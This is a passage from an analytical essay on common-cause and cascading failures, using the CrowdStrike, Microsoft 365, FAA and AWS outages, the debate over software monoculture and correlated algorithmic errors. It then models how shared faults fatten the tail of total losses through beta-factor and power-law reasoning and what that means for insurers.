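In their preliminary report, published in January 2026, the US investigators describe the design of the ELAC software as a "possible contributing factor", which is more cautious than Airbus's announcement. They had not finished by May, when Daniels (2026), a safety engineer, reviewed the case in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* He explains that bit flips are a known hazard at cruising altitude and that aircraft normally survive them because the other computers outvote the one that is wrong. He suspects that L104 added a function that the other computers didn't cross-check, but says that this is a guess. He was also surprised that an upset happened so soon after the new version came out, which suggests that the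 trigger is fairly common.

Airbus blamed intense solar radiation, but SIDC notes that no solar particle storm was in progress on 30 October and considers a cosmic ray from outside the solar system a more likely source of the particle. The University of Surrey's *Expert comment* (2025) compared the event to a violent dive by a Qantas A330 in 2008, which injured more than 100 people. Australian investigators thought a bit flip extremely unlikely in that case. They found that faulty sensor data could mislead the A330's flight control software if two false spikes arrived about 1.2 seconds apart. The triggers differed, but in both cases a rare event on one aircraft exposed a weakness that other aircraft shared.

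The source of the particle affects whether accidents are likely to cluster. Cosmic rays arrive all the time and strike aircraft independently, so the accidents they cause should come one at a time. A solar storm raises the risk for many aircraft at once. One arrived on 11 and 12 November 2025, after the JetBlue upset but before the recall, when the vulnerable software was still in service. Radiation at typical cruising altitudes rose to nearly ten times its normal level, the highest in almost 20 years. SIDC does not link the storm to any accident. It reports that the storm was only a fraction as intense as the largest on record, in 1956. A storm that large might trigger the fault in several aircraft on the same day, before anyone could learn from the first failure.

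## One change that disables many systems at once

People usually create shared triggers, though some, such as solar storms, are natural. For example, a supplier may send the same file to every machine, an engineer may change a setting that all the servers use, or an automatic system may move work from failed servers to healthy ones with the same weakness.

The formula for separate accidents, r × N × D, doesn't fit these failures because it assumes that triggers occur independently. When a single file is the trigger, almost every machine that receives it may fail. The number of failures then depends on how many machines the file reaches before someone withdraws it.

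### CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike releases new versions of its sensor program and, between versions, sends out small data files, called Rapid Response Content, with rules for recognising new kinds of attack. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the outage to a mismatch between the program and one of these files.

In February 2024, version 7.11 of the sensor introduced a template for rules about attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to exchange messages. The template's definition listed 21 inputs, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. The mismatch did no harm as long as no rule examined the 21st input. In CrowdStrike's tests, every rule had a wildcard, which matches anything, in that position, so the sensor never looked for the missing value. The rules CrowdStrike released on 5 March and in three April updates didn't use the 21st input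 either, and they worked as expected, according to the company's *Executive Summary* (2024).

On 19 July CrowdStrike released two more rules, one of which had a specific pattern to match in the 21st position. A program called the Content Validator had checked the file and passed it. It compared the file with the template's definition, which specified 21 inputs, and not with the code that had to supply them.

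Each machine that received the file crashed when programs next exchanged a message. The sensor tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20, so it read memory beyond the end of the list. When an ordinary program makes this mistake, Windows can close it and keep running. But this part of the sensor ran in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an invalid read stops the whole computer. Checking that the 21st position existed before reading it would have prevented the crashes, and CrowdStrike added that check on 25 July.

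CrowdStrike sent rule files to all customers at once because a rule against a new attack protects only the machines that have it, and a gradual release would leave the last customers exposed for longer. The company also regarded the files as configuration data, not code, and tested each one less thoroughly than a new version of the sensor. Each new version goes through Microsoft's certification tests with the rule files current at the time, so the tests can't cover files released later. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* (2024) explains that CrowdStrike released the July file relying on tests from March. Classifying the file as data gave little protection, because a program in the kernel acted on it.

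The file was live for 78 minutes, so if it crashed 8.5 million machines, the average was about 1,800 a second. The rate was probably much higher at the start, when machines that were already online downloaded the file. If so, withdrawing it after ten minutes would have saved fewer machines than the average implies.

### Ten days of repairs

The sensor's driver loads early in start-up to catch malware that runs before other programs. After a crash, a machine would often reload the bad file and crash again before it could fetch the corrected one. Technicians had to start such machines in a repair mode and delete the file by hand.

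Customers and their suppliers restored many machines within hours. Computer Weekly reported that a significant number were working again by 22 July. CrowdStrike counted about 99% of sensors back online as of the evening of 29 July, almost 11 days after it withdrew the file. That was about 200 times as long as the file had been live.

The 99% figure is an imprecise measure of recovery because it is a share of all Windows sensors, including those on machines that never crashed. CrowdStrike notes that the number online normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so recovery may have been complete by then. But at least 8.5 million machines had the sensor, so the remaining 1% is 85,000 or more machines, which could still have been out of action.

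CrowdStrike now tests every new rule, whereas before it stress-tested one rule for each template. It releases each rule to progressively larger groups of machines, waiting after each one. Customers can also choose where and when they receive the files. These changes should work well against a fault like the one on 19 July, because the machines crashed so soon after delivery that a small first group would have revealed the problem.

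But the release system can have a latent fault of its own. In September 2020 Microsoft tried to send an update for its sign-in service to an internal test ring, and a defect in the release software sent it to every ring at once. ZDNet's *Microsoft's Azure AD authentication outage* reports that engineers noticed within five minutes but couldn't use the automatic rollback because the release system's own data was corrupt. They needed about two and a half hours to undo the change by hand.

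### Microsoft 365, 12–13 November 2026

A gradual rollout also gives little protection against a fault that stays dormant until the rollout is over. In July 2026 Microsoft began installing a software fix on the gateway servers that connect people to Exchange Online, its email service. The fix, which contained a new defect, reached servers worldwide over several weeks, and for more than three months nothing went wrong.

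The defect caused lock contention, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*. When several parts of a program share data, they use a lock to take turns. If too many of them need the lock at once, the processor can spend most of its time managing the queue. A server with more processor cores runs more parts of the program at once, so the newer, more powerful machines were more vulnerable. Microsoft had seen no problem in its load tests, which used less powerful hardware and different patterns of traffic.

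Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) lists three conditions that together triggered the defect:

- Maintenance had reduced the number of servers in use. (Microsoft's preliminary account put the reduction at nearly 14% and blamed an unrelated issue.)
- Traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, had moved to the gateways that Exchange Online used. An automatic system made this switch at 01:07 UTC on 12 November, about 15 hours before the outage.
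- North American traffic was at its daily peak.

Microsoft says that servers without the defect would have coped with all three at once. Because of the defect, some stopped responding, and the traffic system sent their work to the servers still running, which then failed too. Microsoft had divided the gateways into partitions to contain failures, but a separate problem stopped the barriers between them from working.

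The engineers took about three hours to establish that the problem was a shortage of working servers, not a surge in traffic. Restarting the servers didn't help for long, because requests had piled up and overwhelmed each server as it returned. The usual tools for undoing a change didn't help either, because they work on recent changes and this one was months old. According to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026), the engineers, working in groups, had to take each server out of service, restart it, apply a patch, restart it again and return it to the pool.

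Teams, OneDrive and SharePoint recovered before Exchange Online because they could move to other infrastructure, as Lacsina explains in *Microsoft reveals how July software bug triggered global outage*. By Microsoft's count, the disruption lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes. The CrowdStrike recovery took far longer, perhaps because customers had to reach millions of separate machines, while Microsoft owned all the servers that needed repair.

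Press reports of Microsoft's preliminary account said that more than 80% of the gateway's servers stopped responding in this outage, but El Cronista gives the final report's figure as more than 80% of those in North America. The worldwide share may well have been lower. A failure could affect the roughly 430 million people who use Microsoft 365, but The Indian Express' *Microsoft outage* points out that Microsoft hasn't disclosed how many of them this outage affected.

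Complaints at least show how quickly the trouble spread. Downdetector, a website that collects users' reports of outages, received reports from 74 countries and territories in about an hour. Reports about five Microsoft services reached 19,650 a minute, compared with fewer than 15 on an average Thursday, according to Business Today's *Microsoft 365 disruption hits 74 countries; Outlook, Teams and Copilot knocked offline*.

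### Common faults and cascades

The CrowdStrike outage was a common fault, meaning that each computer crashed because of the file it had received and would have crashed even if every other computer had kept working. In a cascade, one system's failure overloads or disturbs the next, which would otherwise have survived. The Microsoft outage involved both, since the servers had the same defect and also passed their work to one another.

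An example with invented numbers shows how a shared fault and a cascade can work together. Suppose 100 servers share the traffic, and each handles an average of 70 requests a second at the daily peak. A server could normally handle 100, but the fault makes it stop responding above 88. Traffic never divides quite evenly, so the busiest servers get three or four more requests a second than the average. The Teams traffic adds 5% to the total.

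| Situation at the daily peak | Servers working | Average requests per server |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100 | 70.0 |
| Teams traffic added | 100 | 73.5 |
| 14 servers offline | 86 | 81.4 |
| Teams traffic added and 14 servers offline | 86 | 85.5 |
| The same, after 3 more servers fail | 83 | 88.6 |
| The same, after 13 more servers fail | 73 | 100.7 |

Neither the Teams traffic nor the missing servers alone would cause a failure. With both, the average load is still below 88, but the busiest servers go over the limit and stop. Once three have stopped, the average server is over the limit too. Once 13 have stopped, even servers without the defect would be overloaded, so the cascade no longer depends on it.

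Preventing either the defect or the cascade would have kept this failure small. Servers without the defect would have handled 85.5 requests easily, so none would have failed and passed its work to others. Working barriers between partitions would have confined the overload to the partition where it began, although other partitions under the same strain might still have failed on their own. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026), Microsoft has fixed the defect and plans to prevent cascades by making its failure zones smaller, dividing up the gateways' capacity and changing how Teams traffic behaves during failures.

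Cascades are harder to forecast than common faults. An analyst who knows how many machines will receive a file like CrowdStrike's has a fair idea of how many could crash. In the model, though, 5% more traffic is enough to go from no failures to nearly total failure. Months of trouble-free running at 81 requests per server would not reveal what happens at 86. Adding up the failure rates of single servers would not help either, because those rates depend on how many other servers have already failed.

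### The US flight stop of 13 November 2026

About four hours after the Microsoft disruption ended, the US air traffic network became unstable. Microsoft said it had no indication that its services were involved, according to HeadTopics' *Microsoft outage and FAA flight grounding caused by single network faults*. Two large failures a few hours apart are therefore not evidence that a single change caused both.

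The trouble began at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time and spread to 17 of the 22 regional centres that direct aircraft at high altitude. The FAA stopped departures nationwide until 8:15 p.m., the longest such stop since September 2001. Some radio frequencies and radar feeds at the affected centres kept working, and critical life-saving, law enforcement and military flights continued, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*. Operators cancelled about 12,500 flights that day, though not all because of the stop.

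L3Harris, the contractor that maintains the FAA's network, had been replacing a copper line with optical fibre at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. A new router there began flooding the network with attempts to connect. A router in Amarillo, Texas, where L3Harris had replaced equipment about three weeks earlier, did the same. The network received 1,000 attempts every four to five seconds, and older equipment became unstable. L3Harris stopped the flood by blocking both sites. The FAA then switched off the responsible function on both routers and, as a precaution, on about 60 similar ones.

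This was mainly a cascade. The radio and radar equipment could become unstable without having the same fault as the new routers, because it was on the same network. The modernisation programme is expected to convert more than 3,600 routers, of which 69 were operational, according to FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*. The FAA had therefore put less than 2% of the new equipment into operation when the failure disrupted more than three quarters of the centres. Introducing equipment gradually limits how many machines have a new fault, but a single faulty machine can still disrupt others across the network.

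Whether the routers also had a common fault is still in dispute. On 30 November L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by the change from copper to fibre, and asked the manufacturer to modify its software. The next day FAA administrator Bryan Bedford gave Congress a preliminary analysis that put more weight on the installation. A technician had tried to install the El Dorado router on 21 October and given up. When he tried again on 13 November, the router couldn't configure itself properly because of a fault in the fibre line that he didn't know about. He forced the installation through, and the flood spread over a backup copper line.

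Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told senators on 2 December that L3Harris had misconfigured the router, creating a data loop, and that network monitoring had been inadequate. ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026) reports that his department then asked its Inspector General to investigate the contractor, which said it welcomed the investigation. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which owns the router maker Juniper, said of the routers, "They did not fail", according to The Vanguard USA's *FAA Traces Nationwide Ground Stop to New Routers* (2026).

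Each of these organisations has an interest in where the blame falls, but their accounts can partly be reconciled. The incompatibility may have been a latent fault that the forced installation on a bad line triggered. The Amarillo router somewhat supports this reading, because one technician's mistake in Arkansas doesn't obviously explain why a router in Texas also misbehaved. However, that router may only have been reacting to the flood. If the cause was a local mistake, better supervision may be enough for the rest of the programme, but an incompatibility could affect many of the sites still to be converted.

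The US had also stopped flights nationwide in January 2023, when the system that warns pilots of hazards such as closed runways failed. Moneycontrol's *FAA links computer outage to procedural error* cites people familiar with the review, who said a damaged file had corrupted both the main system and its backup. The two shared a fault, as Ariane 5's guidance units did. Los Angeles Times' *FAA leader faces Congress* (2026) reports that the instability in 2026 also reached both primary and backup lines. The cause this time was a flood of messages that had spread through the network. A clean copy of the file would have helped in 2023, but in 2026 the backup needed to be on a separate network.

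## How shared software and suppliers set the number of systems exposed

How many systems a fault can affect depends on what they have in common, which is often more than their owners know. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) cited research that put Windows at 94% of the US consumer market in 2002, so a fault in Windows could in principle have reached nearly every home computer in the country.

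Market share overstates how many systems a fault can affect when copies of the software differ in ways that change their vulnerability to it. Bruce Schneier (2010) writes in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* that the Storm worm, a malicious program that spread over the internet, hit between 1 and 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. He attributes this to differences in firewalls, antivirus programs, updates and so on. These differences protect less against a supplier's own mistake, because customers set up their defences to let the supplier's updates in.

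A product's market share understates the number of systems exposed when rival products contain the same component. Lipner and Schmidt, in *monocultures are for potatoes, not computers*, note that Unix and Linux systems from apparently independent suppliers shared programs such as BIND, which looks up internet addresses, and Sendmail, which delivers email. Many customers may not have realised that they relied on code their supplier hadn't written and perhaps hadn't examined. Both men worked for Microsoft and were defending it against a critic, but repeated security warnings about these programs support their point.

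The failure of a shared service can also affect firms that don't use it directly, because their suppliers do. Suppose a firm has ten suppliers, and each has an independent one in three chance of relying on a particular cloud provider. The chance that at least one of them does is 98%. Not every such link would stop the firm's work if the provider failed, but the firm may not find out which ones would until that happens.

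### The Amazon outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computers, storage and databases to other companies from groups of data centres called regions. On 19 and 20 October 2025, a failure disrupted most services in its most popular region, Northern Virginia (InfoQ, 2025). The failure began in DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services rely on.

Programs reach DynamoDB by looking up its name in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's address book. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* (2025) explains how the region's entry became blank. One program writes plans that list which machines should receive traffic. Three copies of a second program apply the plans, each in a separate zone of the region so that the work continues if one copy fails. That night, one copy checked that its plan was newer than the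 current one and was then delayed for a long time. Meanwhile, another copy applied a much newer plan and began deleting old ones. The delayed copy then applied its outdated plan, and the clean-up deleted that plan along with every address for DynamoDB in the region. After that, no copy could apply a new plan, and engineers had to repair the system by hand.

AWS ran three copies for safety, but this error could occur only with at least two at work.

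DynamoDB was back in under three hours, but the disruption lasted fourteen and a half hours because other services had fallen behind. EC2, which rents out virtual machines, needs DynamoDB to keep track of its physical servers. When the database returned, EC2 had so many records to renew that they expired again before it could finish, and the engineers had no established procedure for this. But virtual machines already running stayed up, and customers with copies of their tables in other regions could still use those copies.

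Choosing another region did not protect everyone. Many users of Redshift, AWS's data-analysis service, couldn't run queries in any region for about an hour and a half, because a defect made Redshift look up their user groups in Northern Virginia. AWS's support site switched to another region as planned, but a component that handles account data returned invalid answers and locked out legitimate customers. The outage also disrupted sleep for owners of internet-connected mattresses, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*, and few people who buy such a mattress check which cloud region it depends on.

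AWS then switched off both DNS programs worldwide until it could fix the fault. Other regions presumably had the same fault, but the unlucky timing that triggered it occurred in only one. A worst-case estimate therefore has to count the systems that contain the fault as well as those that depend on them.

Customers already depended on DynamoDB in September 2015, when it also failed in AWS's eastern US data centres and caused trouble for companies such as Netflix, according to *Amazon explains database glitch that impacted big customers* (Darrow, 2015).

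### The crop analogy and the replies to it

Geer and colleagues criticised this kind of dependence on Microsoft in 2003. They argued that spare machines don't protect against an attack on a flaw they all share. The remedy is to use more than one kind of machine, as farmers grow more than one crop so that a single blight can't destroy everything. But Microsoft had tied its programs together so tightly that customers couldn't easily replace one. The report's publisher, a trade association, had already criticised Microsoft during the US antitrust case, so the report was hardly neutral, but its argument would apply to any dominant supplier.

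Some critics objected to the cost of diversity. Debating the report in *Monoculture* (Geer and Aucsmith, 2003), Aucsmith pointed out that an airline standardises its aircraft to save on purchasing, operation and maintenance, rather than flying as many types as possible in case a design defect grounds one of them. The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX complicates this comparison, because the variety of the whole US fleet protected travellers, and that variety came from the separate choices of many airlines. A buyer who chooses something different bears the cost alone, while much of the benefit goes to others, so buyers left to themselves will probably choose too little diversity. Three years after the report, eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* reported that businesses were still betting that diversifying would cost more than it returned.

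Lipner and Schmidt had already disputed the analogy with crops in their reply to the earlier critic. They argued that a farmer can't alter a potato to resist a new disease, but a software company can correct a program and offer the new version to millions of users the next day. The company can also put its best people on one product, and customers can train their staff properly on one system. These points are true, and they help explain why Airbus could correct thousands of A320s so quickly. But the channel that sends a repair to every machine can also send a mistake, as CrowdStrike's did.

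The US Air Force faced this choice when it planned to put virtually identical software on all its new desktop computers. A workshop of experts met in October 2007 to consider the risks, and *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008) reports its conclusions. The workshop advised the Air Force to go ahead, because one configuration that experts have checked will have fewer mistakes than thousands that local staff have set up. (The participants believed that such mistakes were the main weakness then, but had no data to confirm it.) It also warned that uniformity makes flaws in the software itself more dangerous, and recommended randomly varying how each copy arranges its memory, so that an attack that works on one copy fails on the next. These changes do little to prevent accidents, because they leave the program's function the same, and a design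 error like the one on Ariane 5 would survive in every copy.

Using a variety of software also increases the number of faults. Schneier, who co-wrote the 2003 report, concluded in 2010 that two operating systems are little better than one, and that a mixed network can be less secure because an attacker can choose its weakest part. eWeek reported that Scott Charney, who debated Geer in 2004, thought protection would require millions of different systems, not two.

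These objections are weaker for accidents, because no attacker is looking for the weakest part. Suppose 1,000 banks run one product, which has one disabling fault per decade. All 1,000 fail once in that decade. If they divide equally among four products with the same fault rate, there are four failures of 250 banks each, and the total damage is the same. If the four suppliers each have less money for testing, and their products have twice as many faults as a result, there are eight failures of 250 banks. The total damage doubles, but the largest single failure is still only a quarter as big, provided that no two products fail together. The objection about divided effort is therefore a good one if the aim is to have the fewest failures overall, but much weaker if the aim is to avoid the largest ones.

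### Shared algorithms

A monoculture can also do harm when nothing breaks. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates with either its own recruiters or an algorithm that both firms can use. The firms then hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

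In a simple version with invented numbers, Ann is worth 100 to whichever firm hires her, Ben is worth 30 and Carl is worth nothing. Each firm's recruiter ranks them correctly 80% of the time and exactly backwards the rest of the time, and the two recruiters make mistakes independently. The algorithm is right 85% of the time, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The table shows the average value of a firm's hire.

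| | Other firm uses recruiters | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses recruiters | 58.2 | 56.7 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 61.7 | 57.5 |

Each firm is better off with the algorithm whatever the other does, so both adopt it and end up with 57.5 instead of the 58.2 they would have had with recruiters. When the shared ranking is backwards, the firms hire Carl and Ben, and nobody hires Ann. This happens 15% of the time, compared with 4% when both use recruiters.

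The loss is small, and it disappears if the algorithm is right more than about 86% of the time. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two conditions, there is always some algorithm that is more accurate than the recruiters but still causes a loss. One condition is that when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, each list's first choice is still better on average than its second. The other is that a firm hiring second does better if its competitor used a less accurate ranking.

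*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) tested whether systems that share components tend to fail the same people. Its measure divides the observed share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. For example, if two firms each wrongly reject 10% of applicants, both would wrongly reject 1% if their mistakes were independent. If the actual share is 4%, the ratio is 4.

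On three datasets for testing algorithmic fairness, sharing training data reliably raised this ratio, generally more for individuals than for racial groups. Sharing a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks, had mixed effects. Failures coincided more when developers trained only a simple layer on top of the unchanged model than when they adjusted the model itself. The experiments used CLIP for images and RoBERTa for text. Both are far smaller than current models, so the mixed result is only weak evidence about them.

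Raghavan has since become less worried about monoculture. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (April 2026), Hedden and Raghavan argued that a shared hiring algorithm need not leave more people unemployed. If the number of jobs is fixed, so is the number of people without one, and the algorithm affects only who they are. They also describe the loss in the 2021 model as modest and limited to particular conditions. They are more concerned that a monoculture may stop exploring, so that a good candidate who has bad luck early on never gets another chance.

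Their suggested remedy is an ensemble, a single algorithm that combines the scores of many. In their hiring simulations with 1,000 candidates, the ensemble picked the best people, separate algorithms came close behind, and a single ordinary algorithm did worst. They admit that building an ensemble may be impractical. Every firm would also depend on that one system, so a faulty update could stop them all.

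In *Monoculture Robust Learning* (November 2026), Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold asked how to train several models on one dataset so that they rarely all fail the same person. If the errors come from random choices during training, retraining with new random choices helps. They prove that the chance of a joint failure can then shrink exponentially with the number of models, provided the training method gives nearly the same result on different samples of data when the random choices stay the same.

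New random choices don't help if the data lack the relevant cases. If a group makes up one in 1,000 of the population, a random sample of 1,000 people has about a 37% chance of including none of its members. If none are included, every model that learns from the sample may reject qualified members of the group. With a sample of 5,000 people, the chance of including none falls below 1%. The specification for Ariane 5's guidance units also lacked relevant cases.

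### The same people or the same moment

In most of this literature, a joint failure means that every system makes a mistake about the same person. Forecasting severity instead requires knowing how many systems fail at the same time, regardless of which people are affected.

Suppose ten banks each wrongly refuse ten loans a day. If they all refuse the same ten people, those people can't borrow anywhere, which is a serious injustice. But the banks make 100 mistakes a day whether or not they refuse the same people, so no single day stands out in a record of losses. If a shared fault stops all ten banks from lending for a day, the record contains one very large event. Hedden and Raghavan's point about a fixed number of jobs doesn't apply here, because a loan that one bank can't make doesn't go to somebody else.

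Systems that use different models can still fail together if they share infrastructure. Two banks with different credit models will refuse different people, but if both run in the same cloud region, one outage can stop them both. Bommasani and colleagues' ratio doesn't measure this risk because it compares only the decisions on each applicant.

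## What correlation does to the distribution of total loss

A shared fault can make a very large loss far more likely without changing the average loss. Suppose each of 100 units has a 1% chance of failing in any year, and each failure counts as a loss of 1. The expected total loss is 100 × 0.01 = 1 a year whether or not the failures are correlated, because it is the sum of the expected losses of the individual units.

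The variance, the average squared distance from the mean, does depend on how the failures are correlated. If the units fail independently, each adds 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099 to the variance, for a total of 0.99 across all 100. In most years no more than two units fail, and the chance that ten or more fail in a given year is about 8 in 100 million.

Now suppose that the only possible cause of failure is one shared fault, which disables every unit or none. Each year there is a 99 in 100 chance of losing no units, which is 1 below the mean, and a 1 in 100 chance of losing all 100, which is 99 above it. The variance is therefore 0.99 × 1² + 0.01 × 99² = 99, which is 100 times what it was before.

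For the cases in between,

variance = N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × ρ]

where N is the number of units, p is each unit's chance of failing, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between any two units. It is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. Because N multiplies ρ, a correlation too weak to notice between two units can dominate a large fleet. With ρ = 0.01, the variance for 100 units is about twice what independence would give, and for 10,000 units it is about 100 times.

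A record as short as ten years would probably mislead an analyst into thinking that the fleet with the shared fault is the safer one. That fleet has a 90% chance of going ten years without a failure, while the independent fleet has only a 37% chance of going one year without a failure.

### The beta-factor model

Most real units can fail from both shared and independent causes. Reliability engineers describe this mixture with the beta-factor model, in which a share β (beta) of each unit's failure probability comes from a common cause that disables every unit at once, and the rest comes from causes that affect each unit independently. With β = 0.1, the 1% failure probability in the example splits into 0.1% from the common cause and 0.9% from independent causes.

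| 100 units, each failing with probability 0.01 a year | Independent (β = 0) | β = 0.1 | Shared fault only (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Variance | 0.99 | 10.7 | 99 |
| Chance of a year with no loss | 37% | 40% | 99% |
| Chance of losing ten or more | 8 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Chance of losing all 100 | Practically zero | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |

In the middle column, nine tenths of the risk to each unit is still independent, and an ordinary year looks much the same as in the first column. But the chance of losing ten or more units is over 10,000 times higher. Nearly all of that chance comes from the common cause, so it is close to β × p.

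Even a β of 1 in 130,000 would double the 8 in 100 million chance calculated by assuming independence. No realistic record of failures could show that β is smaller than that. If units have any software in common, the figure that assumes independence is little use for estimating large losses.

### How engineers estimate beta

Since the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, nuclear engineers have regarded common causes as a dominant reason that redundant systems fail, according to *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013). The simplest estimate of β is the share of a component's recorded failures that had a common cause. If 2 out of 40 did, the estimate is 5%, but the usual 95% confidence interval runs from 0.6% to 17%. Better record-keeping doesn't solve this problem, because good plants have few failures of either kind to record.

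Analysts therefore often use a range. *Generic and adaptive probabilistic safety assessment models* (2021) treats every value from 2% to 20% as equally likely for components within one safety system. For failures that cross from one system to another in the same plant, it uses 0.02% to 2%. In the 100-unit example, the first range gives a chance of between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 500 of losing ten or more units.

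Software is even harder to model. In *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures in High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation* (2022), Bao, Zhang and colleagues observe that there is no consensus method for modelling software reliability in nuclear plants. Industry guidance from 2021 avoids this problem by assuming that the software fails throughout a safety system and calculating how much that would add to the plant's risk. Bao and colleagues object that this cautious assumption hides the safety gained from digital equipment. They prefer to score a design on how well it guards against shared failures and convert the scores into a β, which can range from 0.001 to 0.3. The chance of losing ten or more units is about 1 in 100,000 at the bottom of that range and about 1 in 330 at the top.

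As a rough check, the Tandem computers withstood 82% of software failures in actual operation, which suggests a β of around 0.18. But β also depends on how the trigger reaches the copies. It must be close to 1 when all the copies receive the same bad file, and close to 0 when the trigger is a broken sensor on one aircraft. A value estimated from a few components in one plant is therefore a poor guide to a fleet of millions unless the triggers arrive in the same way.

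### Two meanings of "heavier tail"

The shared fault makes large losses among the 100 units more likely than independent failures would, and in that sense the tail is heavier. But it doesn't produce a power law. With the all-or-none fault, the probability of losing more than x is 1 in 100 for every x from 0 up to 100, and then it drops to zero, which never happens under a power law.

A fleet can never lose more than its size multiplied by the harm per unit. Correlation makes a loss near that maximum more likely but doesn't change the maximum. Evidence that copies fail together is therefore not, on its own, evidence that the tail exponent is lower.

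In his warehouse model, Perrier treats the dependence between stages of work separately from the power-law tail. He describes the dependence with a copula, a function that joins several distributions into one. The tail comes from the distribution he assumes for the robot's rare extreme failures, and it would still be there if the stages were independent.

### When footprints follow a power law

The cap applies to a fleet of known size, but a forecaster usually doesn't know which product will fail next, and products differ enormously in how many people use them. If the number of users per product follows a power law, total losses can follow one too.

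Suppose a fault is equally likely to occur in any product, disables every copy and costs $100 per copy. Suppose also that each product has between 1,000 and a billion copies in use, and that the chance of it having more than n copies is 1,000/n. This is a power law with an exponent of 1, which roughly describes the sizes of US firms. One fault in ten then costs more than $1 million, one in 1,000 costs more than $100 million, and one in 100,000 costs more than $10 billion. The largest possible loss is $100 billion, because only a billion machines in the world could run the most popular product.

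A cap that high makes the average loss finite, but the average is still hard to estimate from past failures. Each tenfold range of losses, from $100,000 to $1 million and so on up to $100 billion, adds about $230,000 to the average, so the six ranges together bring it to about $1.4 million. A record of 1,000 failures would contain only about one loss above $100 million, and its average would be below $900,000 more often than not.

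Harm per copy also varies from fault to fault, so the next step is to multiply two uncertain factors. Call the footprint N and the harm per copy H, and let P(N > n) = (m/n)^a, where m is the smallest footprint. For a given H, the loss exceeds x when N exceeds x/H, which has probability (mH/x)^a. Averaging over all values of H gives, for large x,

P(N × H > x) ≈ m^a × (average of H^a) × x^(-a)

If H has a thinner tail than N, the average of H^a is finite. It multiplies the probability of large losses by a roughly constant factor but leaves the exponent at a. This is Breiman's lemma, and *Simple models for multivariate regular variations and the Hüsler-Reiss Pareto distribution* (2017) gives the exact conditions, including that the two factors are independent. If H has the heavier tail, the product has H's exponent instead. The product of two independent power-law factors therefore has the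 smaller of their two exponents, and if the exponents are equal, the product keeps that exponent, as *Essays on regular variations in classical and free setup* (2011) confirms.

This rule limits how a shared footprint could change the distribution of financial losses from nuclear incidents, which has an exponent of about 0.7. If a shared fault struck several plants at once and did the same damage at each, and the number of plants struck followed a power law with an exponent of 1, very large losses would be about three times as likely as before, but the exponent would still be 0.7. The tail would become heavier in the second sense only if the footprint's exponent were below 0.7.

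Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, studied 956 losses of personal data between 2000 and 2008, largely thefts in the US, and found a heavy tail that seems to come mostly from footprints, in this case the sizes of the organisations. The largest losses at an organisation grew roughly as its number of employees to the power 1.3. If organisations' sizes have a tail exponent of 1, this growth alone implies an exponent of 1/1.3, or about 0.77, for the number of records lost. They measured 0.7, give or take 0.1. They inferred that once someone had broken into an organisation, a small loss was hardly more likely than a large one, so the tail came mainly from differences in organisation size. Within each size group the tail was cut off, at a higher point for larger organisations, as expected from the argument about caps.

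A newer paper, *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026), measures footprints directly, using insurance claims to count the organisations hit in each of more than 150 cyber events. A power law with an exponent of about 0.74 fits the counts, though other curves fit about as well. Both datasets consist largely of deliberate attacks, and attackers choose their targets, so accidents might be distributed differently. For instance, if suppliers test popular products thoroughly enough that the chance of a disabling fault is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of copies, the exponent in the $100-per-copy example rises from 1 to 1.5.

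### Why more policies do not help an insurer

An insurer manages risk by selling many policies, so that total claims in any year are close to their average. Suppose each policy covers one unit from the earlier example. The table shows the standard deviation of total claims (the square root of the variance) as a multiple of expected claims.

| Number of policies | Independent failures | β = 0.1, one common cause for all |
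|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 3.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 3.1 |

When failures are independent, insuring a hundred times as many policies makes the total loss ten times more predictable relative to its average, but with the common cause, adding policies barely makes it more predictable. An insurer with 10,000 independent policies needs enough money for about 135 claims to cover its losses in all but one year in 2,000. With β = 0.1, it needs enough for all 10,000, because the chance that every policyholder claims in a given year is 1 in 1,000.

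Value at risk, the most popular measure of this risk, can fail to show the difference. It is the loss that a firm will not exceed with some stated probability, say 99%. For 100 policies it is 4 claims both when the policies are independent and when β = 0.1, because the common cause occurs too rarely to affect it. Perrier also describes expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 1% of years, which is 4.4 claims for the independent policies and about 14 with β = 0.1.

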